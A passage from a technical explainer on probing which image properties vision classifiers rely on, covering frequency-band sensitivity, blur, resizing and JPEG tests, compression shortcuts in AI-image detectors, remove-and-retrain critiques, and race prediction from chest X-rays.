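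To measure each network's frequency profile, the researchers used the attacks themselves. An attack may change each pixel only slightly, so it should concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. They collected the attacks that succeeded, computed the share of their energy in each octave and subtracted the shares for the ordinary network. Then they correlated these differences with the gains in robustness:

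| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human band) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

A correlation of 0.98 means that the networks had almost the same order on both measures. It is weaker support for the human band than it looks, because it comes from only ten networks. The shares also add up to 100%, so more energy in one band means less in another, and the four correlations are not independent. Both the profile and the robustness score came from the same kind of attack.

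Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes to push them toward particular frequency bands. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with copies whose phases were intact only in the chosen band. They trained five networks for each condition and tested them with adversarial attacks on otherwise unaltered photographs.

Training toward the human band changed the profile as intended but made the networks less robust, the 50% version more so than the 30% version. Training toward low frequencies changed the profile far more than matching brain activity had, yet robustness stayed about the same or rose slightly. Networks trained toward both bands had a profile similar to that of the brain-matched networks but were still less robust than the ordinary network.

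The opposite experiment also showed no special role for the human band. Scrambling only that band during training reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. Filtering the training images instead of scrambling them shifted the profiles less precisely and did not improve robustness.

The published formula for the human-band mask needs checking because, taken literally, it centers the mask at about 23 cycles per image, below the band the mask should preserve. If the formula counts octaves upward from 1.75 cycles, as Subramanian and colleagues do, the center is about 40 cycles per image, as intended. This second reading is more likely, because the trained networks' profiles rose in the intended band.

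Shao and colleagues conclude that the brain-matched networks' frequency profile is probably a by-product of learning more humanlike representations and can't account for most of their robustness. Training toward a band teaches a network which frequencies to use, but the network may extract different features from them than a brain-matched network does. In line with this, most networks trained toward a band were no more similar to the brain recordings than the ordinary network was. The experiment does not show whether building a frequency preference into the network's design would work better than altering its training images.

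A frequency profile therefore describes how a model responds to changes in each band, but does not by itself explain the model's other behavior. If a skin classifier is most sensitive at 28 to 56 cycles per image, the tester can expect noise in that band to cause errors. To claim that this sensitivity also makes the classifier robust or more reliant on shape, the tester would have to change the profile and check that the other behavior changes with it.

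## Testing fine detail with resolution, blur and compression

Photographs usually lose fine detail because the camera is out of focus, a website shrinks the picture, or a phone compresses the file. Tests that blur, shrink or compress images remove detail less precisely than a Fourier filter, but they also show how a model will handle photographs like these.

### Gaussian blur

The strength of a Gaussian blur is σ, the spread in pixels of the weighted average that replaces each pixel. The blur weakens every wave in the image without moving it. The share of a wave's amplitude that survives is:

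share left = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

Here f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. On a 224-pixel image, 28 cycles per image is 28 / 224 = 0.125 cycles per pixel. With σ = 2, the exponent is −2 × 9.87 × 4 × 0.0156 ≈ −1.23, which leaves 29% of the amplitude. The table gives the share left at other frequencies and strengths:

| Cycles per image | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 98% | 93% | 73% |
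| 14 | 93% | 73% | 29% |
| 28 | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 56 | 29% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

Doubling σ moves the whole curve down by one octave. A blur of σ = 2 halves the amplitude at about 21 cycles per image when the image is 224 pixels wide and at about 60 when it is 640 pixels wide, so testers should report the image width along with σ.

A Gaussian blur causes no ringing, but it has no sharp cutoff. A blur strong enough to nearly erase the waves at 56 cycles also removes a quarter of the amplitude at 14 cycles. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show which frequency band the model needed, and blur is an equally imprecise way to suppress texture.

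### Shrinking and enlarging

Shrinking a 224-pixel image to 56 pixels and enlarging it again also removes fine detail. A row of 56 pixels can hold at most 28 cycles, and enlarging cannot bring back anything finer.

The finer waves sometimes show up as coarser ones instead of disappearing. If an image of striped fabric has 40 cycles per image and is sampled at 56 points, the stripes look exactly like stripes at 56 − 40 = 16 cycles. Unless the program removes the fine stripes before sampling, the enlarged picture contains a coarse pattern that was never on the fabric, and the model may respond to it.

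To prevent this aliasing, the program has to average neighboring pixels before shrinking the image, using a wider area for larger reductions. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* found that the Python library PIL widened its filter this way, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default. In a fourfold reduction, a bilinear filter of fixed width averages only 4 of the 16 pixels that each new pixel replaces. It turns the fabric's stripes into false coarse stripes with 85% of the original amplitude. A plain average of all 16 pixels reduces this to 37%, and a bilinear filter of the proper width reduces it to 11%.

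Bicubic and Lanczos filters come closer to a sharp cutoff than bilinear ones, and the same study recommends bicubic filters that widen as the reduction increases. Enlarging an image by copying each small pixel into a 4 × 4 square creates artificial steps, whereas bicubic enlargement produces smooth transitions.

### JPEG compression

A JPEG encoder cuts the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and represents each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, so these lose the most precision.

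The quality setting scales the steps. According to libjpeg-turbo's *jcparam.c*, part of a widely used JPEG library, quality 50 uses a standard table unchanged. Above 50, the program multiplies the table by (200 − 2Q)%, where Q is the quality, and below 50 by (5000 / Q)%. The resulting steps for brightness are:

| Quality | Multiplier | Step for the uniform pattern | Step for the finest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
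| 95 | 10% | 2 | 10 |
| 75 (default) | 50% | 8 | 50 |
| 50 | 100% | 16 | 99 |
| 10 | 500% | 80 | 255 (the cap) |

Suppose the finest pattern in a block has a strength of 40. At quality 95, 40 / 10 = 4, so the pattern survives exactly. At quality 50, 40 / 99 rounds to 0 and the pattern disappears. At quality 75, 40 / 50 rounds to 1 and the decoder restores the pattern with a strength of 50, so compression can also exaggerate some of the detail it keeps. On average, JPEG acts roughly as *FAIR* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, describes it: a low-pass filter that destroys fine texture.

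Low JPEG quality adds edges between the blocks. At quality 10, the step of 80 means a block's average brightness can change only in jumps of 10 gray levels, so a smooth sky breaks into visible squares. By default, libjpeg-turbo also halves the color resolution horizontally and vertically, so a JPEG test weakens fine color detail too. Quality numbers are not comparable between programs that use different quantization tables.

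### Lost detail and smaller objects

Testers often confuse two ways of lowering resolution. Suppose a dog is 120 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. If the tester shrinks the image to 112 pixels and enlarges it back to 224, the dog is blurry but still 120 pixels wide. If the network receives the 112-pixel image directly, the dog is only 60 pixels wide, and filters that learned to respond to larger dogs may miss it.

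Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, measured how much the size of the input matters. They trained a ResNet-50 on 224-pixel ImageNet images and tested it on inputs of other sizes:

| Input width in pixels | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 76.6% |

The network did best at 288 pixels, a size not used in training, because random cropping enlarges parts of the training images. With standard settings, an object appears on average about 0.80 times as large at test time as it did in training. Enlarging a 224-pixel test image by 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 compensates for this and gives 280 pixels, which is close to 288.

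The 29.4% at 64 pixels therefore reflects more than missing detail. The objects were also smaller, and the network's last feature maps shrank from 7 × 7 to 2 × 2 cells. Averaging over so few cells changed the values that reached the final classifier. For example, the share of those values that were zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%.

To separate these effects, the tester can shrink each image once, then test the network on both the small image and a copy enlarged to the original size. Suppose accuracy is 70% on the enlarged copies and 55% on the small images. Both versions contain nearly the same detail, so the 15-point gap must come mainly from object size and the smaller feature maps. The comparison works only if the software doesn't automatically enlarge small files, as many preprocessing programs do. Neither test rules out the possibility that the model fails because the images are unfamiliar,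 a problem that also affects tests with reduced-resolution X-rays.

### How much blur people and vision-language models tolerate

An early comparison, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), found that people were more robust than three well-known convolutional networks to nearly all the image distortions it tested.

Current vision-language models do better, but they don't surpass people. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, October 2026) compared 14 models with four people's results from an older benchmark. The people had named objects from 16 classes in grayscale photographs, each shown for 200 milliseconds at one of eight blur levels. Each model received 160 photographs per level.

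Blur lowered accuracy in all 14 models. In seven of them, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, the total loss was statistically equivalent to people's, which Chen defined as 0.80 to 1.25 times as large. Chen also estimated how much blur it took for accuracy to fall halfway to chance. By this measure, four models matched people, and none tolerated more blur than people did.

A model and a person can make a similar number of errors but on different photographs. Agreement about which photographs they got wrong was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest agreement between a model and people was 0.35, nearly as high as the 0.40 between two people.

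The test had only four observers, and the brief exposure may have made the task harder for them than for the models. People might do better if they could study the blurred photographs for longer, so the results do not show that any model handles blur as well as a person with unlimited time.

Describing poor eyesight in the prompt does not have the same effect as blurring the image. When the models received sharp photographs and a prompt describing a person with eyesight loss that matched the blur, their accuracy did not fall meaningfully. Even when the prompt described the most severe loss, they named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly.

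Models can seem almost unaffected in milder tests. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a blur of σ = 2 lowered the accuracy of several versions of Qwen models by 0 to 4 percentage points on 100 images. But the images came from a pool that two models had already answered correctly, which probably favored simple images.

An answer that stays the same as the image is blurred can also mean that the model isn't using the image. Zhou and colleagues therefore tracked whether each answer stayed the same at every blur level, and how often those unchanging answers were correct. In one example, a model read different numbers from the image as the blur increased but still gave the same correct difference between them, so its stable answer is poor evidence that it could still read the numbers.

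### AI-image detectors that learned compression and size

Compression and resizing can themselves predict the label. A detector of AI-generated images is especially vulnerable to this because it relies on faint traces that people can't see, and compression and resizing leave the same kind of traces.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined GenImage, a large collection for training and testing such detectors. Its real photographs come from ImageNet, where most are JPEGs saved at quality 96. Its fakes come from eight generators and are saved as PNGs, which compress images without losing detail. Each generator's fakes are all one size, such as 128 pixels for BigGAN and 1,024 for Midjourney, while the real photographs vary in size.

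When the researchers compressed the fakes, ResNet-50 detectors began to classify many of them as real, even at JPEG quality 95. Compression could have erased the traces left by the generators, so this result alone doesn't prove that the detectors had learned to recognize JPEG files.

Real photographs have no such traces to erase, so the researchers compressed PNG photographs of faces. A detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.5% of the uncompressed PNG photographs as real. This rose to 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. The detector might have reacted to block edges or to the loss of fine detail, but either way it used the effects of compression as evidence that a picture was real.

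The size test used detectors retrained on images with matched compression, since the original ones classified almost any JPEG photograph as real. The retrained detectors made more errors on real photographs that were similar in size to their training fakes. The BigGAN detector, for example, made errors mainly on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. A network that resizes everything to 224 pixels can still detect such differences, because large and small photographs are resized by different amounts.

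On test images saved at quality 95, matching the compression of the two classes in training raised average accuracy from 53.9% to 67.2%. Matching image size as well raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy across generators from 71.7% to 82.7%, although it trained on fewer than a quarter as many images. The second step also balanced the content of the two classes and changed the cropping, so matching size may not account for the whole gain.

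However, the accuracy of detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images fell by about 7 points on images from Wukong, another generator with 512-pixel output. Their earlier success on Wukong had probably depended partly on the shared image size.

### Why matching the files is difficult

A common remedy is to compress training images at random. Grommelt and colleagues point out that the two classes still differ, because this compresses the real photographs for a second time but the fakes for the first.

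Saving every image with the same program and JPEG tables removes differences in the final file format. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) did this for all the images in its experiments. But traces of earlier compression may remain in the pixels.

Starting from uncompressed images is safer. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tested its detector, B-Free, on a collection that stores both real and generated images without JPEG compression. However, even images that look identical can differ in fine detail. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) used part of an image generator to reconstruct real photographs. A detector based on spatial frequency flagged 93% of the reconstructions as fake, although they looked the same as the originals. The difference could be a useful trace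 of the generator or the loss of compression marks that were in the originals.

An image's earlier compression can also distort a robustness test. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that compressing the GenImage pictures at quality 50 seemed to improve one detector. The real images were already JPEGs, so compression initially affected the fakes more. Correcting for the difference in formats changed the trend, but not for every generator. On BigGAN images, the area under the ROC curve still rose from 0.879 to 0.979.

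Sometimes the file header is enough to reveal an image's label. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined a collection in which all the sampled real images used one JPEG table and all the sampled fakes used another. Detectors that worked on this collection failed on a set of screenshots, either because rescaling and recompression had destroyed the JPEG cue or because the new pictures were too different. Testing the detectors on screenshots of the original collection would help separate these explanations, since different content could not explain a failure there.

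### Measuring the shift in each class

*BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) proposes measuring, separately for real and fake images, how processing changes a detector's score. If C(x) is the predicted probability that image x is AI-generated and T(x) is the processed image, the score shift is C(T(x)) − C(x). The method averages the shifts within each class and adds the two averages. The overall measure is the absolute value of this sum, averaged over several strengths of T.

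If compression makes the detector less certain about both classes, real images move up toward 0.5, fakes move down toward it, and the shifts roughly cancel. If both classes move the same way, the detector has a bias toward one answer. To demonstrate this, they trained three detectors on 800 real and 800 generated images that differed only in how they were compressed:

| Training images | Shift for real | Shift for fake | Overall |
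|---|---|---|---|
| Random compression in both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Only the real images compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 | 1.06 |
| Only the fakes compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 | 0.88 |

When every test image is compressed, one of the last two detectors calls nearly everything real and the other calls nearly everything fake. Both have an accuracy near 50%, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

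Among six published detectors, the overall measure for JPEG ranged from 0.08 for B-Free to 1.07 for AIDE. Compression pushed AIDE's answers strongly toward "real", yet its average accuracy rose on one pair of collections. AIDE had tended to call the uncompressed real photographs fake, and the shift corrected many of these errors. Using about 500 images per generator gave nearly the same results as using 1,000.

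The overall measure can also be high without a compression shortcut. Suppose a detector gives real photographs a score of 0.02 and recognizes fakes by a genuine trace. If compression erases the trace, the fakes' scores fall by 0.60, but the real photographs' scores can fall by at most 0.02. The sum is about −0.60, although the detector never learned a compression shortcut. Shifts toward "real" among real photographs, as in the test with faces, are stronger evidence of a shortcut.

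### Swapping the processing between classes

The same approach works for other classifiers. Suppose the psoriasis clinic saves compressed JPEGs and the eczema clinic saves uncompressed files. The tester can proceed as follows:

1. Compare the formats, JPEG tables and dimensions of the two classes' files.
2. Find the least processed originals available for both classes.
3. Make an untouched copy, a compressed copy and a shrunken and re-enlarged copy of each image, and save the results without further loss.
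4. Measure accuracy and score shifts for each class separately.
5. Test every pairing of processing and class, including the reverse of the training data.

The last step matters most. Suppose the classifier gets 95% of a class right when its processing matches the training data and 45% when it doesn't:

| | Eczema uncompressed | Eczema compressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Psoriasis compressed** | 95% | 70% |
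| **Psoriasis uncompressed** | 70% | 45% |

Compressing every image lowers accuracy from 95% to 70%, which looks like ordinary sensitivity to compression. Swapping the processing between the two diagnoses lowers it to 45%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Lost detail alone would not normally push accuracy below 50%, so a result well below that would point clearly to a learned link between processing and diagnosis. Because 45% is close to 50%, the tester needs enough images to rule out chance. The tester can then apply a blur that removes a similar amount of detail to check whether the classifier responds to softness in general or to JPEG marks.

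Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, used a similar design on 47 networks that convert images into embeddings. They gave each test photograph the most common label among its nearest neighbors in a training set, and varied which training photographs had the same processing as the test photograph. Accuracy fell only slightly when none did, but for some networks it changed much more when only the photographs of the right class, or only those of the wrong classes, had the same processing. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.

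CLIP and similar models were the most affected, and networks trained without labels the least, possibly because their training includes heavy cropping and color changes. When Ramos and colleagues trained a vision-language model with such changes, its embeddings contained less information about how images had been processed.

Cameras also leave traces in their images, and a tester cannot swap the camera after a photograph is taken. Ramos and colleagues therefore photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then asked each network to match a photograph from one camera to the photograph of the same subject from the other. A network that was almost always correct when the wrong choices came from the other camera could fall below 85% accuracy when they came from the same camera as the query. Testing the two clinics' cameras this way would require photographing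 the same patients with both.

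## Telling reliance on a property from sensitivity to unfamiliar images

Suppose the psoriasis classifier scores 0.90 on ordinary photographs and 0.62 on gray ones. The drop could have any of three causes:

- The network used color, and the gray photographs have none.
- The conversion damaged something else. A pink border on tan skin of the same brightness, for example, disappears in grayscale.
- The network had never seen a gray photograph, and its filters respond oddly to one whatever it shows.

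If accuracy had stayed at 0.90, that result would be ambiguous too:

- The network never used color.
- It used color when color was there, and fell back on another cue, such as the rash's borders, when it wasn't.
- Its training included gray or recolored pictures and taught it to do without color, as happened to the robot models trained with color jitter.

### What an unfamiliar image can do to a network

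Unfamiliarity alone can cause large errors. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. The network correctly labeled one intact picture as a flatworm. With some squares blacked out, it labeled the picture "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", and the label was wrong whether the squares covered the most important, least important or random regions. A tester who had covered only the worm's head might have concluded that the network relied on the head.

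Across many pictures with half of the squares removed, the answers were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. If most of a model's errors on altered images go to one or two classes that resemble the alteration, the model is probably reacting to the alteration. Checking for this pattern takes no extra work.

With a vision transformer, the tester can avoid the problem by deleting the tokens for a region instead of painting over it. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer usually gave the same answer or a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. But the tester can remove only regions this way, not color or texture, because those properties have no tokens of their own.

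### Remove and retrain

Another remedy is to train a new network on altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a procedure on this idea, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They designed it to compare heatmap methods:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
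2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average color of the data set.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with five training runs.

If the heatmaps marked the pixels that matter, a network trained on images without those pixels should do badly. As a baseline, the researchers also removed pixels at random. With 90% of the pixels gone, an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet to 0.5%. A network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to recognize most of the images, so missing information can't explain most of the ordinary network's drop in accuracy.

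Retraining can recover accuracy that a model lost because it relied on the removed property, so recovery doesn't prove that the loss came from unfamiliarity. Suppose a model receives three numbers. The first is signal plus noise, and the other two are both copies of that noise. The model subtracts half of each copy from the first number, which leaves the pure signal. If a tester replaces the third number with zero, half of the noise stays in the answer and accuracy drops. A retrained model would subtract the whole of the second number and do as well as before, even though the original model relied on the third.

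Something similar happened when Hooker and colleagues ran a test on artificial data. Each example had 16 numbers, all sharing a noise term, but only four contained the signal. When the researchers removed the 12 numbers without signal first, the original linear model quickly got worse but the retrained ones did not, which they took as a point in favor of retraining. But a least-squares model can use those 12 numbers to cancel the shared noise, so the original model probably got worse at least partly because it relied on them.

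They acknowledge that the retrained network is not the network under study. They test several levels of removal because, if several inputs contain the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed.

### Critics of retraining

In this benchmark, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random choice at finding important pixels. The only two methods that clearly beat random choice both combine many gradient maps made from noisy copies of the image. Later work suggests that some of these rankings are artifacts of the benchmark.

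Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting part of a bird photograph without consulting any model. One deletes scattered pixels and the other deletes a single rectangle of the same total area:

| Area removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels | 76% | 71% | 62% |
| Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle | 66% | 28% | 5% |

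Removing scattered pixels destroys little information because neighboring pixels resemble one another, but removing a rectangle can erase the whole bird. A heatmap method can therefore score well just by marking compact areas. When Song and colleagues blurred the heatmaps before choosing which pixels to remove, the score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring a heatmap can't add information about the network.

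The revision in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different fault. Many heatmaps give negative scores to pixels that count against the model's answer. Removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves these in place, and they often trace the object, so the new network can learn from them. The revision instead keeps the highest-scoring pixels and deletes the rest, so a good heatmap should lead to high accuracy.

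On three small data sets, all three heatmap methods did worse than random choice under the original procedure. With this reversal, when the best pixels stayed, Integrated Gradients did better than the other two. However, it did no better than random choice for a type of transformer trained on ImageNet.

Cai and colleagues also replaced full retraining with adjusting only the final layer, which turns internal features into class scores. They froze the original network's inner layers, so most of the network under study stayed the same. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training rounds, this was about 100 times faster than full retraining.

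### Reading a two-by-two table

The same logic applies when the tester removes a property instead of pixels. Suppose the tester trains a second network of the same design on gray copies of the skin photographs. These are invented accuracies:

| | Tested on color | Tested on gray |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on color** | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| **Trained on gray** | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The 0.88 shows that gray photographs contain nearly all the information this kind of network needs. Color adds only about 2 points to what brightness provides. The original network's 0.62 therefore can't be due to a lack of information in the gray photographs.

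The table doesn't show whether the original network relied on color. A network that learned the clinics' color casts and little else could score 0.62 on gray photographs, but so could one that learned the shape of the rash and responds badly to gray input. Retraining would reach 0.88 in either case, because the new network has to learn from the information that remains in the gray photographs. So we can't treat the 26 points between 0.62 and 0.88 as a measure of unfamiliarity, or the 2 points between 0.88 and 0.90 as a measure of the original network's reliance on color.

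The network trained on gray images, which scored 0.85 on color photographs, could not have learned to use color as a cue. It therefore lost those 3 points either because the color photographs were unfamiliar or because color interfered with its processing of brightness. Unfamiliar images evidently can have only a small effect on the score. But the original network is a different one facing the opposite change, and it may be more fragile.

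Retraining would be more informative if it failed. If the new network had reached only 0.64 on gray photographs, and neither more training nor a different design had improved that score, the gray photographs would lack most of the evidence. The original network's 0.90 must then have come largely from something the conversion removed, either color itself or contrast that existed only in color.

### Predicting race from degraded X-rays

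A well-known medical study shows that retraining can establish a lot about whether information is available in images, but little about whether a model relies on it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally consider almost impossible. The main network's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.97 to 0.99, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks also succeeded with CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

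The researchers first looked for an obvious explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the list of diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Bone density seemed plausible, so they capped the brightest pixels, which are mostly bone, and trained new networks. These still reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 on two data sets. However, the AUC was only 0.75 after training on data with equal rates of disease across groups, which fits less well with the other results.

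They then degraded the X-rays in many ways. Some experiments trained new networks on the degraded images, and others altered only the test images of a network trained on ordinary ones. The preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), makes clear which was which and gives several of these figures:

| X-rays | New network trained on them? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 160 × 160 pixels or larger | Yes | Above 0.95 |
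| 32 × 32 pixels | Yes | 0.78–0.79 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| A wide middle band of frequencies removed | Yes | 0.82 |
| One ninth of the image blacked out | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image, enlarged | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Noise added | No | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | No | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions marked by Grad-CAM covered | No | 0.67 or higher |

Networks trained on high-pass filtered X-rays did well even when radiologists could no longer tell that they were X-rays. Low-pass filtering seriously reduced performance only when it had visibly ruined the image. When the images were divided into ninths, the top row gave 0.87 or 0.88 and the bottom center only 0.60, so the evidence was widespread but uneven.

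Gichoya and colleagues conclude that they could not isolate the responsible features by location, frequency or anatomy. This is sound as a conclusion about what information is available in the images. Coarse structure, fine detail and most parts of the image all contain information that predicts race, so a new network could still learn to predict it after any single property was removed.

The results do not show which of these cues the original network used. It could have relied almost entirely on fine detail, while the networks trained on low-pass images learned a different cue because that detail was gone. The blur result is compatible with this, since the original network's AUC on blurred X-rays was about as low as that of a network trained on 4 × 4 thumbnails. Unless the blur was extreme, the blurred images contained far more information than 16 pixels, so the original network either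 relied on the missing detail or performed poorly because the images were unfamiliar.

### Whether diagnostic models use the same information

Even if information about race is available, a network trained to find disease may not use it. In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues froze such a network and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.86, so the features contained information about race, but the network's original final layer may have ignored it.

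Sutariya and Petersen (2026) make the same distinction in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. They cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which networks trained to detect a single disease from X-rays encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ImageNet. A network trained without X-rays can't have learned a racial shortcut for diagnosis, so the comparison suggests that the diagnostic networks had learned little or no such shortcut.

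They also tested whether preparing the X-rays differently reduces this information. Each row describes a diagnostic network trained and tested on one kind of image, with AUCs from an outside data set:

| Preparation | Predicting race | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Local contrast equalization | 0.624 | 0.738 |
| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Masking everything outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 |

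Cropping removed some information about race with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Masking removed more but made diagnosis worse, perhaps because it creates artificial edges or deletes useful context. On the original hospital's data, neither made race clearly harder to predict. Cropping narrowed the average gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups from 0.078 to 0.068 on the outside data but slightly widened it on the original data, so the benefit to patients is uncertain.

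Researchers also disagree about where the cue comes from. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that scanning practices could explain their results, because the networks worked across hospitals and because all patients in two of their data sets were scanned the same way. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses language models to describe differences between sets of X-rays, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors such as how staff take the image. Such descriptions are again evidence that a cue is available, not that the network uses it. A direct test would change one scanning factor, such as the direction of the beam, in the same patient's image and check whether the prediction changes.

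### Identifying which generator made an image

In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both availability and reliance. They gave four image generators the same prompts and trained a ResNet-50 to identify which generator made each image. The classifier was right for 100% of images from new prompts, where guessing would give 25%. People choosing between just two generators were right 63% of the time.

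Shuffling patches of the images did little to hide their source. Accuracy was 99.4% with patches 32 pixels wide, 97.0% with 16-pixel patches and 92.5% with 8-pixel patches. It was still 84.7% when images were reduced to 2 × 2 pixels. The researchers trained a new network for each setting on images altered in the same way, so these figures show that small patches contain enough evidence to identify the generator, but not that the original network ignored layout. Layout was informative too, since a network given only the objects' silhouettes was right 59.5% of the time.

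In another experiment, the researchers computed 225 numbers from each image, sorted them into seven categories such as color and texture, and trained a small network on all of them. It reached 99.84%. To measure availability, they trained separate networks on one category each. To measure reliance, they kept the full network fixed and shuffled one category's values among the test images, so that an image might get the color values of one picture and the texture values of another. Five of the categories show the contrast:

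| Category | Accuracy of a network trained on it alone | Accuracy of the full network after shuffling it |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 99.8% | 89.5% |
| Spatial frequency | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Residual noise | 99.3% | 96.6% |
| Color | 93.3% | 96.4% |
| Tone (brightness and contrast) | 91.3% | 98.9% |

Spatial frequency alone was enough to identify nearly every image, yet the full network hardly relied on it. Color alone was less informative, but shuffling it reduced the network's performance more. Ranking the properties by how informative each was alone would therefore have given the wrong order for how much the network relied on them.

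Shuffling spatial frequency has a small effect, possibly because the texture and noise values contain some of the same information. Shuffling also creates unusual combinations of values, so part of each drop could be due to unfamiliarity. However, each category's values come from a real image, which makes them less strange than a constant or random noise would be.

### Sham transformations

To learn what the original network relies on, the tester needs controls that leave that network mostly or entirely unchanged. One is a *sham transformation*, which disturbs the image about as much as the real transformation but leaves the suspected property intact.

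In the skin example, grayscale turns a patch with the RGB value (200, 150, 130) into (163, 163, 163). The channels change by −37, +13 and +33, a root-mean-square change of about 30 levels. Darkening every channel by 30 levels changes the patch by about the same amount but preserves the differences between channels, which contain most of the color cast.

Suppose the classifier loses 28 points in grayscale and 4 points when the tester darkens the images. If the two changes are equally unfamiliar and their effects add up, about 24 of the 28 points come from the loss of color. The first assumption is doubtful, because photographs often vary in brightness, so a dark picture is probably more familiar to the network than a gray one. It helps to add a less familiar sham change that also preserves color, such as faint brightness stripes of the same strength, and to subtract the largest sham loss from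 the grayscale loss.

Two alterations with matched pixel changes can still destroy different amounts of information, as the scattered pixels and the rectangle show. A stricter alternative is to match the amount of class information lost, as Jiang and colleagues did for shape and texture.

Strengthening a transformation can't replace using a different one. If blurring weakens both texture and outlines, doubling the blur weakens both further, and the tester still can't tell which of them the model needed. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) argues formally that identifying which inputs a system uses requires enough independent changes to cover all the candidates.

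### Updating normalization statistics or the final layer

Part of a drop in accuracy can come from an easily corrected mismatch between the transformed images and statistics the network stored during training. Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, use *batch normalization*, which stores the average and standard deviation of each internal feature's responses to the training images. When the network processes a new image, it subtracts the stored average from each response and divides by the stored standard deviation.

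Suppose a feature's response has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on color photographs, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on gray ones. A response of 2 is strong for a gray photograph, but if the network normalizes it with the stored values from color photographs, the result is (2 − 4) / 2 = −1, a below-average value. Normalizing with values measured on gray photographs gives (2 − 1) / 1 = +1.

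The tester can run a few hundred gray images through the network to update these averages and standard deviations, then test again. This requires no labels and leaves the learned weights unchanged. If accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.84, the network can classify most gray photographs with its existing filters, and much of the original drop came from shifted averages. The network might still use color when it is present. If accuracy stays at 0.62, the network may rely on color, or the gray images may disrupt it in a way that new averages can't fix.

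The images used for the update should have the same mix of classes as the test set, because a batch of mostly psoriasis images would shift the averages too. Most vision transformers don't store such averages, so this control doesn't apply to them.

A larger change is to adjust only the final layer on gray images, as Cai and colleagues did on images with pixels removed. If accuracy recovers, the frozen features still contain evidence of the disease when color is missing. The original final layer may not have used that evidence, so the result is less informative about the original network than a test that changes no weights, though more informative than full retraining.

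### Swapping the property between classes

Swapping the color casts between the two diagnoses is the most direct control because a network that relies on the cast should tend to mistake each disease for the other. Its accuracy should then fall below 50% for both.

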